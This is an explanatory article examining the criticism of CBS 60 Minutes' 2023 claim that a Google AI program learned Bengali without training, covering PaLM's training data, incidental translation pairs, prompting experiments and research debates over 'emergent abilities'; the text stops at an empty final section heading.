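# The criticism of CBS 60 Minutes' April 2023 report on Google's AI

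## What the programme said and how researchers answered

On 16 April 2023, *60 Minutes*, a weekly news programme on the American network CBS, broadcast a long report from inside Google. The correspondent Scott Pelley questioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and several senior staff about artificial intelligence. About twelve minutes in, Pelley described what he called "emergent properties", skills that AI systems pick up unexpectedly. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, his example is a Google program that "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in Bengali, "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know".

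Researchers objected because Google's own paper listed Bengali among the languages in the model's training data. They thought CBS had falsely told millions of people that a machine had taught itself a language, and that Google stood to gain from the story.

Pelley's report contained most of the background needed to see why the claim struck them as impossible. About six minutes before the Bengali passage, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, explained how the company's new chatbot, Bard, arrives at its answers. He said "peanut butter and?" to Pelley, and Pelley said "jelly". Manyika said Bard does the same sort of thing by predicting the most probable next words from what it has learned.

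A program of this kind is a language model. Before anyone uses it, its makers train it on a large body of text, called the training data, which engineers measure in tokens (words or fragments of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers stored in the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write a sentence, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text so far and predicts again.

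In Manyika's example, "peanut butter and" is the prompt, the text that a user gives to a finished model. A prompt affects the answer but does not change what the model has stored. A few lines of Bengali in a prompt could hardly supply the language's vocabulary and grammar, so a model that answers them in good Bengali must have learned most of it earlier, and the obvious source is its training data. Pelley's sentence suggested that the model learned the language after it was prompted. This was also hard to reconcile with his narration a few minutes earlier that Bard had "read most everything on the internet", which contains a good deal of Bengali.

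The broadcast came at a tense moment for Google. In February 2023 Microsoft had connected its search engine, Bing, to a chatbot built on technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Google had only just released Bard in response, and AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) said it had done so "somewhat hesitantly". Quartz's account of the interview noted that Elon Musk and others were calling for a pause in the development of more powerful models. The audience had known chatbots for only a few months and was receptive to the idea that developers were losing control of them.

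### Who said what

Three people speak in the Bengali passage, and the editing runs their remarks together. Pelley made the claim about training as narrator, over footage of an unnamed program answering questions in Bengali. Rev's timed transcript, *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, also attributes the line to the narrator.

Manyika then said that with "very few amounts of prompting" the program "can now translate all of Bengali", and that Google had therefore begun a research effort aimed at a thousand languages. This was a large claim about translation, but he did not say on air that the program's training data contained no Bengali.

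Pichai then said that "there is an aspect of this" which people in the field call a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs can be seen but whose inner workings are not understood. CBS aired his answer without the question, so viewers could not tell whether "this" meant the Bengali case or language models in general. Nobody from Google said on air that the model had learned without Bengali data. Pelley may have been paraphrasing something he heard off camera, but neither CBS nor Google has said so publicly.

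The claim became stronger as it was repeated outside the programme. On the day of the broadcast, the *60 Minutes* Twitter account posted the clip with the words "One AI program spoke in a foreign language it was never trained to know", which Al-Sibai quoted in full in *Google Surprised When Experimental AI Learns Language It Was Never Trained On*, an article for the technology site Futurism. The tweet changed "adapted" to "spoke" and left out the prompting. Al-Sibai's headline went further. "Trained to know" could mean that nobody set out to teach the program Bengali, but "trained on" makes a false claim about its training data. Al-Sibai also wrote that Manyika had "admitted" this.

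Other outlets made similar changes. Quartz described Manyika as discussing how a Google system "taught itself Bengali". International Business Times UK's headline, *Google's AI shocks engineers by learning new language without human assistance*, added the claim that engineers were shocked. In Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, where Bengali is the national language, Asia News Network ran the story on 21 April as *Google’s AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023), but included a line under the headline warning that experts had already shown this to be untrue.

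Some articles also attributed Pelley's words to Pichai. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* printed Pelley's sentence as a direct quotation from Pichai, although the article was written to debunk the claim. *Google AI teaches itself Bangla*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard, made the same mistake, in phrasing so similar that one article probably borrowed from the other. By 26 April, Khare's *Google Bard Learnt Bengali on Its Own* (2023) was attributing the discovery to Pichai in its headline. Fox News credited Pichai with the claim that Google's programs had learned skills nobody trained them in, which is narration in the broadcast. The error is unfair to Pichai, who had said on air only that some people see emergent properties in these systems, that others see "just algorithms", and that the question called for humility.

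Analytics India Magazine, The Business Standard and Khare also wrongly identified the program as Bard. Neither Pelley's narration nor the Twitter post named the program, but the broadcast encouraged the mistake. Bard had been the main subject of the preceding nine minutes, and less than a minute after the Bengali claim, Pelley wondered aloud whether Bard had drawn one of its short stories "from that black box". Most viewers would have assumed that the program was Bard. TweakTown did, reporting that Manyika's colleagues had given Bard several lines of Bengali, and so did the researcher who did the most to rebut the claim.

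### The researchers' answers

On 17 April, Margaret Mitchell (2023), a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, opened a Twitter thread by writing that *60 Minutes* was saying that Google's "Bard model" knew a language it had never been trained to know. She wrote that she had looked into what this could mean and that "it appears to be a lie".

Mitchell's evidence came from Google's research paper on PaLM, a large language model the company had presented in 2022. The paper's datasheet, a standard form on which developers record what went into a system, listed Bengali. Pichai himself had shown PaLM answering questions in Bengali at that year's developer conference. BuzzFeed News reported Mitchell's explanation of what viewers had seen: if a model trained on Bengali is given Bengali, "it will quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali". She added that an AI system could not produce well-formed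 sentences in a language to which it had never had access.

Mitchell's evidence that the claim was wrong is strong, but her thread is less consistent about motives and offers little on what anyone at Google or CBS knew. She called the belief in "magic" properties useful to Google's public relations and concluded, "Unfortunately, it is disinformation." Disinformation implies an intent to mislead. Yet in the same thread, as The Daily Beast quoted it, she suspected that Google's executives "literally don't understand how it works" and had an incentive not to find out. People who do not know that a statement is false are not lying when they make it, though they may well be negligent.

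Mitchell knew both Google and the kind of document she was citing. In testimony to the US Senate, Mitchell (2024) described her work on rigorously documenting AI systems, including their intended uses and how well they perform for different groups of people. She had co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru until Google pushed Gebru out in December 2020 and dismissed Mitchell the following February. According to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), a source said Mitchell had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's complaint of discrimination. According to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*, Google said it dismissed her because she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, in part by taking confidential documents out of the company.

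A dispute over a research paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", led to the two departures. The paper argued that larger language models are not always better, and that they can string words together convincingly without understanding them, as a parrot does. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists its authors as Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a thin disguise for Mitchell. Two of the broadcast's leading critics had therefore written together, two years earlier, against reading too much into fluent text, and one of them had reason to resent Google. This history may matter when weighing their remarks about motive, but it does not affect the datasheet, which Google wrote.

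Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington who later wrote a book with Hanna about exaggerated claims for AI, *The AI Con*. She responded to the broadcast in a Twitter thread, then expanded it into a blog post in which she called the interview "painful to watch" and accused CBS and Google of peddling hype. She referred readers to Mitchell's thread for the training data and focused more on Manyika's sentence, asking what "all of Bengali" means and how anyone tested it. This objection would hold even if PaLM had not been trained on any Bengali. A team can measure how well a model translates a given set of sentences, but no test covers a whole language, with its dialects, registers and specialist vocabularies, and Manyika mentioned no test at all.

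Bender also criticised the exchange that followed. Pelley had put it to Pichai that Google did not fully understand its system but had still "turned it loose on society". Pichai replied that nobody fully understands the human mind either. In her blog post, which AIwire quotes at length, Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand" because Pelley had asked why a company releases products it does not understand, and human minds are not products that companies release. She argued that the comparison invites people to think of Bard as a sort of person whose behaviour they must put up with, which shifts responsibility from the company to the software. She told BuzzFeed News that the same confusion makes it harder to write good regulation.

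Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who is not related to Margaret, had posted first. The technology writer Azeem Azhar (2023) shared Margaret's thread the next day, calling it a "great piece of detective work", and the thread's opening post linked to one of Melanie's. Melanie hoped that a journalist would review the whole segment as a case study in how not to cover AI.

M. Alex O. Vasilescu, a researcher at MIT, argued from general principle rather than from Google's paper. Vasilescu wrote that a model could not respond in Bengali unless its training data included Bengali or it had learned an overlapping language such as Assamese, Oriya or Hindi. This claim is slightly weaker than Margaret Mitchell's because it allows for a model to gain some ability in a language from related ones. PaLM's datasheet lists Bengali, so that exception isn't needed to explain the model's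 responses.

Two other critics quoted in the Fox News report focused more on conduct than on technology. Abeba Birhane, a senior fellow in trustworthy AI at Mozilla, called the interview "irresponsible" and said Pelley and Pichai should both have known better. Brian Merchant, technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, called it a "disaster" and blamed CBS for not consulting a credible AI scholar or technology journalist.

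### What CBS did afterwards

CBS gave BuzzFeed News no comment on the record and did not reply to Fox News. A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program in the clip was PaLM, which was separate from Bard and whose technology Google later built into Bard. Margaret Mitchell had therefore named the wrong program in her first post, though she had consulted the right datasheet. The Daily Beast reported nothing from CBS on whether the claim about training was true. Google did address that claim, telling BuzzFeed News that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali and that the skill PaLM had not been trained in was translation.

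CBS appears never to have corrected the claim. Its online transcript still contains Pelley's sentence. The editor's note at the foot says only that CBS edited the text to reflect the video accurately, and Pelley's sentence does match the video, since Rev's transcript has the same words. CBS News' companion article, *The AI revolution*, retells much of the report without mentioning Bengali. The omission is poor evidence that CBS had second thoughts, because the article gives no reason for it and a shorter version has to leave something out.

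CBS repeated the report on 9 July 2023, according to its *Episode Guide*, this time alongside an interview with Nicolas Cage. The guide gives the same description as in April, "Exploring the human-like side of AI at Google." It is unclear whether CBS changed the narration for the repeat. If it didn't, it broadcast the Bengali claim again twelve weeks after Mitchell's thread.

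## What it means to say PaLM was not trained on Bengali

Pelley's phrase "not trained to know" can mean three things, and people arguing about it after the broadcast switched between them. The strongest claim is that PaLM's training data contained no Bengali. A weaker one, which Pichai had made in 2022, is that the data contained no translations between Bengali and English. The weakest, and the only one Google's spokesman defended, is that nobody at Google set out to teach the model to translate, whatever the data contained.

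### Whether the data contained Bengali

Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens. According to BuzzFeed News, the PaLM paper reports that 0.026% of them were Bengali, which would be about 203 million tokens. The Daily Beast took a figure of roughly 194 million from the paper's datasheet. The two figures probably come from the same count, since source code made up 5% of the data and 0.026% of the other 741 billion tokens is 193 million.

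A later Google Research paper, *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), tests PaLM on school mathematics in eleven languages and gives Bengali's share as 0.006%. That implies about 47 million tokens, less than a quarter of the other figure. It is unclear why the two differ so much.

Even the lower figure is a lot of text, though. If the average Bengali word took four tokens, 47 million tokens would be nearly 12 million words, or more than a hundred long novels. The claim that PaLM had no Bengali to learn from is false, and Margaret Mitchell was right to say so.

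### Whether the data contained translations

Pichai presented the Bengali demonstration at Google's developer conference in May 2022. BuzzFeed News quotes him as saying there that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English." Parallel sentences are sentences paired with their translations. Engineers normally build translation software from millions of them, so a model that translated without any would be impressive.

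A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) reported in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* that they had searched PaLM's training data for such pairs. Cherry and Foster worked at Google. The team split the data into passages of at most 2,048 tokens, each a document or part of one, and used a program to label the language of every token. They counted a passage as bilingual if it had at least ten consecutive tokens in English and at least five in another language.

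Next they looked for translations inside the bilingual passages. They split each passage into sentences and used another model, LaBSE, to convert every sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. If a Bengali sentence and an English sentence in the same passage have similar enough lists, one is probably a translation of the other. The team kept the close matches and threw out unlikely pairs, such as those in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other.

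For Bengali they found:

- 826,933 passages in Bengali alone
- 64,012 passages that mixed Bengali and English
- 43,046 translation pairs, spread over 16,138 of the mixed passages

Two of the pairs had the label "Bengali:" in front of the translation, the format researchers usually use to ask a language model for a translation. The team found more than 30 million pairs across all 44 languages in the study.

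These counts are rough. Briakou and colleagues list errors in identifying languages, splitting sentences and matching them, and they expect their tools to do worse on web text and on less common languages. They checked bilingual passages by hand only for French, where 5 in a sample of 100 were mistakes. They also trained translation systems from scratch on the French pairs, and these did almost as well as systems trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection. They report no such checks for Bengali. The method also misses translated words and phrases shorter than a sentence.

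So the true number for Bengali could be well above or below 43,046. Pichai was right only if it is zero and every one of those matches is a mistake, which is very hard to believe. He may well have been sincere, though. The translations entered the training data by accident, as part of ordinary web pages and books, and an executive who knew that Google had added no translation data could easily have concluded that there was none.

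### What survives of Google's reply

Jason Post, a Google spokesman, was more careful than Pichai when he answered BuzzFeed News. He said Google had trained PaLM on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including English and Bengali, but had not trained it to translate, answer questions in a question-and-answer format, or transfer information from one language to another while answering. Post said PaLM "learned these emergent capabilities on its own", which he called an impressive achievement.

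His point that Google had never denied training PaLM on Bengali seems to hold. Pichai was discussing translations in his 2022 statement, and he assumed that PaLM had learned some Bengali. The nearest thing to a counterexample is in a Google blog post. *Understanding the world through language* says PaLM can answer questions "in new languages with very little additional training data". A reader might take "new languages" to mean languages absent from the original training data, but the line does not mention Bengali, and it implies that the model needs some additional data.

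Post was also right about intent. Briakou and colleagues call what they found "incidental bilingualism" because nobody had put the translations there on purpose.

The phrase "on its own" is more doubtful. When a web page gives an English sentence followed by its Bengali translation, the model has to predict the Bengali one token at a time during training, and it predicts better if it uses the English. This amounts to practice in translation, and PaLM's training included thousands of these unplanned exercises. Something similar is probably true of answering questions, since half of the training data was social media conversation, where people often ask and answer questions.

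Post's statement also does not support the broadcast's claim. Pelley had said that the program was not trained to know a *language*, while Post defended the claim that Google had not trained it in certain *skills*. In doing so, he confirmed that Google had trained PaLM on Bengali.

### What the prompt contributed

If Mitchell is right that a prompt in Bengali draws on Bengali the model already learned in training, a prompt that only indicates which language to use should help nearly as much as one that shows how to translate.

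In an experiment that comes close to testing this, Briakou and colleagues had the full PaLM translate 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia into Bengali, varying only the prompt. They scored the results with chrF, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a human one. Even a good translation scores well below 100, because a sentence usually has more than one good translation.

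| Prompt | chrF | Outputs in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Names both languages in English | 27.8 | 66.5% |
| Names English, then gives the Bengali word for "translation" | 40.6 | 90.4% |
| Names each language in its own script | 43.5 | 99.5% |
| Names both languages in English and adds five example translations | 47.2 | 100% |

Showing the model five example translations raised the score by 19.4 points over the plain prompt. Writing the languages' names in their own scripts, with no example translations, raised it by 15.7 points.

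The last column shows that a third of PaLM's outputs under the plain prompt were not in Bengali, which may explain the lower score. If those outputs scored zero and the rest scored as well as outputs from the native-script prompt, the overall score would be about 29, close to the 27.8 that the team measured. So PaLM probably wrote Bengali about equally well under both prompts, and the plain one often failed to make clear which language to write. Once the prompt included five examples, how it named the languages made almost no difference (47.2 against 47.1). This is good evidence for Mitchell's account. The examples added a few points, but the prompt mostly drew out an ability that PaLM already had.

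The scores give less support to Manyika's claim that the program "can now translate all of Bengali". PaLM's best score in Bengali was 47.2, against 70.7 in French, 65.4 in German and 51.6 in Hindi. These comparisons are rough, because chrF depends partly on how a language builds and spells its words. Still, Bengali scored about average for the less common languages in the study. Its score on encyclopedia sentences suggests that PaLM's Bengali translations were useful but uneven.

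### Whether PaLM needed the translations

Finding Bengali-English translations in the data does not prove that PaLM used them to learn to translate. It might have learned from separate Bengali and English text, helped by translations between other languages. Testing this would require retraining the model without the Bengali-English translations, which is extremely expensive for a model of PaLM's size.

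Briakou and colleagues tested the effect of removing translations on models much smaller than PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers stored in a model; PaLM has 540 billion). They trained one version of each on a sample of PaLM's data and another on the same sample with the translation passages replaced by other bilingual text. The translation passages made up only about 0.5% of the sample, but translation scores fell without them. For French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with five examples in the prompt, the smaller model's average fell about 40%, from 14.8 to 8.9 on BLEU, a score that counts matching words and phrases. The larger model's average fell about 10%, from 30.4 to 27.4. If the effect keeps shrinking as models grow, PaLM may have depended on its translations even less, which would support Google's case.

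The experiment settles little about Bengali, because the small models could barely translate it. Even with five examples and the translation passages left in their training data, they scored 3.6 and about 4.6 chrF from English into Bengali. Removing the passages raised one score slightly and lowered the other, but neither change means much at scores this low. From Bengali into English, the larger model's BLEU score fell from 5.8 to 2.8. This is weak evidence that the translations mattered, since the model was close to useless with or without them. These models also learned from only about an eighth as much text as PaLM. It remains unknown how much PaLM's Bengali depended on its 43,046 translation pairs.

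### Languages missing from the training data

Mitchell's broader claim is that no AI system can produce well-formed sentences in a language it has never had access to. Bengali does not test this claim. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, is a better test because it has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web.

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues asked several language models to translate using reference material on Kalamang in their prompts, including parts of a grammar book of about 500 pages. In 2024, Google repeated the test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose prompt could hold the entire book. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from English into Kalamang, the best result in 2023 scored 45.8 chrF and Gemini scored 59.1. A linguist working from the same materials scored 57.0.

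Accounts differ on whether Gemini beat the human. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes the models in both studies as falling short of the human. Google's own report, quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, claims only "a similar level to a person learning from the same content". That is probably the safest description, since the gap was two points. The test was also easy. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that it used only 50 short sentences in each direction, so the 59.1 does not show that Gemini's Kalamang was better than PaLM's Bengali.

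Aycock and colleagues also tested which parts of the book helped Gemini translate. They separated its example sentences, which come with English translations, from its explanations of grammar, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. They scored the results with chrF++, a variant that also takes word order into account. Translating into Kalamang with no materials, Gemini scored 11.0, below the 18.9 they got by looking up each word in a dictionary. It scored 22.6 with the explanations alone, 30.8 with the examples alone and 34.4 with the whole book. The examples make up less than a fifth of the book. They attribute the whole book's small lead over the examples to the extra words it contains, and found no evidence that Gemini could use the grammar explanations to translate.

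Later work has mostly confirmed that examples and vocabulary matter more than grammar. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model (4 billion parameters) for translating other rare languages well with reference material in the prompt. The model then scored 35 chrF when translating into Kalamang, which it had not practised, while a version that worked without any reference material scored 17. Leaving out the dictionary lowered the score by about 8 points, leaving out the example sentences by about 7, and leaving out the grammar passages by between 1 and 2.

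Petty and colleagues are more optimistic about grammar. They invented languages, so that they could not be in any training data, and gave the models only the rules, the vocabulary and a sentence to translate. OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect when the grammar was tiny and the sentences were short, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need. It typically picked the wrong word, made one up or left one untranslated. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that a model can follow the grammar of a language it was not trained on.

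Native speakers are needed to judge whether the results are "well-formed", as Mitchell put it, and most of these studies did not ask any. Shaw and colleagues did, for Kanuri, a language with nearly ten million speakers in and around Nigeria but few digital resources. They found that models were better at conveying meaning than at producing natural, grammatical sentences, and that a grammar book without example translations was not enough. However, the models may already have seen some Kanuri in training, and Google Translate has covered the language since 2024. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of this research, calls translations from Kalamang and similar languages into English, which the model already writes well, "almost usable".

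Mitchell's claim therefore holds only if "access" includes the prompt. A model can produce passable sentences in a language missing from its training data if the prompt includes a dictionary and many translated examples. The Daily Beast went further and wrote that even the most advanced model could not learn a language from a few prompts. That looks too strong now that one very long prompt has been enough for simple Kalamang. But a model does not retain what it learns this way, so it needs the book again next time. In the footage CBS broadcast, someone only typed questions in Bengali. Given only those questions, a model that had never encountered the language would have done about as badly as Gemini did in Kalamang without the book.

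## What "emergent" means and whether the Bengali case fits

Pelley introduced the Bengali story as an example of "emergent properties", which he explained by saying that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". This makes one claim about how a system learned and another about what people expected of it. The second can be true without the first, since a program may surprise its makers simply because they did not know what was in its training data.

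Bender objected to the term itself. In a tweet quoted by BuzzFeed News, she wrote that it "seems to be the respectable way of saying AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical technology that could learn on its own and outperform people. "It's still bullshit," she added. She has a point about the broadcast, because Pichai's examples when he used the term were "to be creative, to reason, to plan", which is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

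Her remark is less fair to the research literature. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Google employees, gives the definition that researchers cite most. Its examples include narrow skills that anyone can test, such as adding three-digit numbers, unscrambling the letters of a word and recognising toxic comments.

### Six definitions

Researchers do not agree on a definition, though. In *Position*, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) found them using the term in at least four ways, and split one of those into two further readings. The table applies all six to PaLM. It separates knowing Bengali from translating it because Pelley made a claim about the language, while Google later defended a claim about translation.

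| An ability is emergent if | Knowing Bengali | Translating Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| the developers did not explicitly train for it | No | Yes |
| the model learned it from its training data | Yes | Yes |
| small models lack it and large ones have it | Unknown | Yes, on thin evidence |
| it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow | Unknown | Unknown |
| the training data had nothing to learn it from | No | No |
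| the data had something to learn it from, but the developers didn't know | No | Probably, until May 2023 |

Google spokesman Jason Post used the first definition when he called translation an emergent capability. But Google had trained PaLM only to continue text, so almost everything PaLM could do was emergent in this sense. Bengali itself does not qualify, because Google knowingly included it among the training languages.

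Some researchers use "emergent" in nearly the opposite sense, for whatever a model learns from its training data. Rogers and Luccioni suggest calling these abilities "learned properties". PaLM's Bengali fits this definition, but abilities of this kind are unremarkable.

Most viewers probably took Pelley to mean that the program had never had any Bengali to learn from. Rogers and Luccioni know of no language model ability that has been shown to be emergent in this sense. Researchers would have to show that nothing in the training data could have taught the model the skill, and they have no reliable way to do that. It is much easier to show that an ability is *not* emergent, and PaLM's datasheet does that for Bengali.

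The last definition fits translation better, since Google probably did not know that PaLM's data contained translations until Briakou and colleagues found them. Oddly, this means PaLM's translation stopped being emergent when they published, although nothing about PaLM had changed. Rogers and Luccioni remark that, by this definition, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. Bender made a similar point in her blog post, writing that people who "create ignorance about the training data" are bound to find a system's performance surprising. Bjarnason (2023) quotes the line in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*.

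Google's best argument relies on Wei and colleagues' definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The experiments by Briakou and colleagues offer some support, since their two small models could barely translate into Bengali and the full PaLM did much better. The evidence is weak because they tested no models of intermediate size and the small models were also trained on much less text. Still, Google could fairly call PaLM's Bengali translation emergent in this sense.

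But an ability can be emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense and still come directly from the training data. Rogers and Luccioni point out that when a large and a small model learn from similar data, the large one should do better because it has more capacity to learn what the data contain.

### School mathematics in Bengali

Shi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for Google in *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*. They had professional translators translate 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages. Each problem needed two to eight steps. They gave PaLM the problems, with six solved examples in each prompt. In some prompts the examples gave only the answer, and in others they showed the reasoning, so that PaLM would write out its own. The table shows the share of problems it solved.

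| How PaLM answered | Bengali | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 17.2% | 19.6% | 22.0% |
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 46.0% | 46.4% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning in English | 46.4% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning in English, after Google Translate had put the question into English | 53.2% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

When it reasoned in the language of the question, PaLM solved 115 of 250 problems in Bengali and 116 in French, though by the paper's figures its training data contained about 550 times as much French as Bengali. (With the PaLM paper's higher figure for Bengali, the ratio is still well over 100.) A test of this size could easily miss a gap of a few points, but such a large difference in data might have been expected to produce a much bigger one. Earlier research on smaller models had found that the amount of text in a language mattered a good deal for difficult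 tasks.

Shi and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-3, and its scores show that this result was not inevitable. GPT-3 solved only 6.4% of the problems when it reasoned in Bengali, but 41.2% when Google Translate had first put them into English. So it could do much of the mathematics but handled Bengali poorly. PaLM solved 46.0% in Bengali and 53.2% after translation, a difference of only about seven points.

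PaLM did not need solved examples in Bengali either. When the examples were in six other languages and PaLM reasoned in English, it solved 48.4% of the Bengali problems. With examples only in English, it solved 34.4%.

PaLM most likely learned to reason through such problems mainly from English and other widely used languages, and applied that skill to questions in Bengali. Its small stock of Bengali text is unlikely to have included much worked mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that models can transfer knowledge from common languages to rarer ones "to some extent". This impressive ability is close to one of the skills that Post listed, carrying information across languages while answering a question.

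CBS reported something different, however. PaLM had to understand a Bengali question before it could apply mathematics to it, and it had learned to understand Bengali from Bengali text. Similarly, someone who studied mathematics in English and speaks Bengali at home can solve a problem written in Bengali without having learned the language from the problem.

Shi and colleagues call the ability emergent, citing Wei and colleagues. They mean that PaLM solved few of the problems until it reached 62 billion parameters. The smaller versions did badly even though all sizes of PaLM were trained on the same amount of text in each language, including Bengali.

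### Whether the jumps are real

Wei and colleagues also described a characteristic pattern in which models do no better than chance up to a certain size and then improve sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

Suppose that a correct answer is five tokens long, and that a model has the same chance *p* of getting each token right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then *p*⁵. Four models of increasing size, each 20 points better than the last on single tokens, would score as follows:

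| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right, out of five | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of a hundred questions, the smallest model would probably get none right, so a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false for real models, but they think the approximation is good enough to reproduce the published curves.

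They tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted only exact answers, accuracy on longer sums jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With a larger set of questions, even the small models produced exact answers more often than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

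The same doubt applies to the mathematics test used by Shi and colleagues. A problem can require as many as eight steps, and a model that gets only seven of them right receives no credit, so gradual improvement at each step could look like a sudden ability to solve problems.

One reply is that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones people care about. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, later updated with work from 2026) gives the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. The answer is nearly right if scored by the number of digits that need changing, but it is off by 7,000. Rogers and Luccioni answer that the jump may then be a property of the score and not of language models in particular, since Schaeffer and colleagues produced similar jumps in a very simple image-processing network.

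I think both sides are right here, about different questions.

A jump in performance that disappears under a different score is poor evidence that something changes abruptly inside a model, but it still matters for predicting when a model will become useful or dangerous. A smoother score helps with that prediction only if researchers can tell in advance which value corresponds to a working ability. In his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the difficulty of predicting emergence from smaller models as his first reason for finding it notable.

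Some jumps in performance also remain when researchers score the models differently. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests over the course of training. They measured how often the models chose the correct option and how much probability they gave it. Both measures improved sharply once the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

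More recent work, which Berti and colleagues review, makes the picture more complicated:

- Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of publicly available models on twelve tests and found no sharp jump on any of them.
- Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The change from learning almost nothing to learning a lot was sharp, and it also depended on the model's size.
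- Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models of each size on tasks such as counting and addition, varying the random starting point. Near the critical size some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between, while the chance of success rose smoothly with size.

Gu and colleagues' result suggests how a small model could have almost no ability in a language as rare in the data as Bengali while a large model has it, though they studied biographies, not languages, and nobody has tested this on PaLM. Zhao and colleagues' result is a reason to distrust any curve drawn from one model of each size, because chance variation between training runs could create a jump or hide one. PaLM's published Bengali scores come from one model of each size, so they cannot show whether the ability appeared suddenly.

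### Emergence as a change inside the model

Melanie Mitchell, who had hoped that a journalist would review the *60 Minutes* segment as a case study, later co-wrote a more fundamental criticism of the term "emergent". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that neither surprise nor a sudden jump is enough to make a property emergent. In physics, they say, a property is emergent when a system organises itself, abruptly or gradually, so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule.

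They are especially wary of emergence claims about systems that learn. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so their collective flow is something new. A language model has billions of parameters that training has individually adjusted to fit human writing, so it may have an ability merely because that writing contained examples of it. To call an ability emergent, researchers would need to find a compact mechanism inside the model that explains it.

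For PaLM's Bengali, such a mechanism might be an internal representation of meaning that Bengali and English share. Shi and colleagues tested only PaLM's answers, which are consistent with such a representation but don't show that it exists. By this standard, the claim that PaLM's Bengali was emergent is unproven, and the translations in its training data make it harder to prove.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite view. He argues that these abilities are emergent in the same way as phenomena in physics and biology, because each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic but nobody can predict from it what the whole network will be able to do. Rogers and Luccioni accept something like this, but add that it applies to most neural networks, including simple ones that sort reviews into positive and negative. Even if Havlík is right, his argument does not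 support CBS's report, because an ability can be emergent in his sense and still be learned from relevant training data. One of his examples is a network that learns to recognise cats from many pictures of cats.

### Pichai's two views

Later in the interview, Pelley asked how Bard could write so movingly about human pain if it was only predicting the next word. Pichai answered that some people see only algorithms repeating text from the internet, while others see creativity, reasoning and planning. He recommended humility. Bender replied in her blog post, which AIwire quotes, that a humble company would not release "unscoped, untested systems" and leave everyone else to cope with them.

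A model can learn from its data and then do something new with it, so the two views are not the only options. PaLM solved 46.0% of the problems newly translated into Bengali, which counts against the idea that models only repeat text. But this result does not support the Bengali claim, which was about the data Google's program had learned from.

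## Whether the report was uncritical

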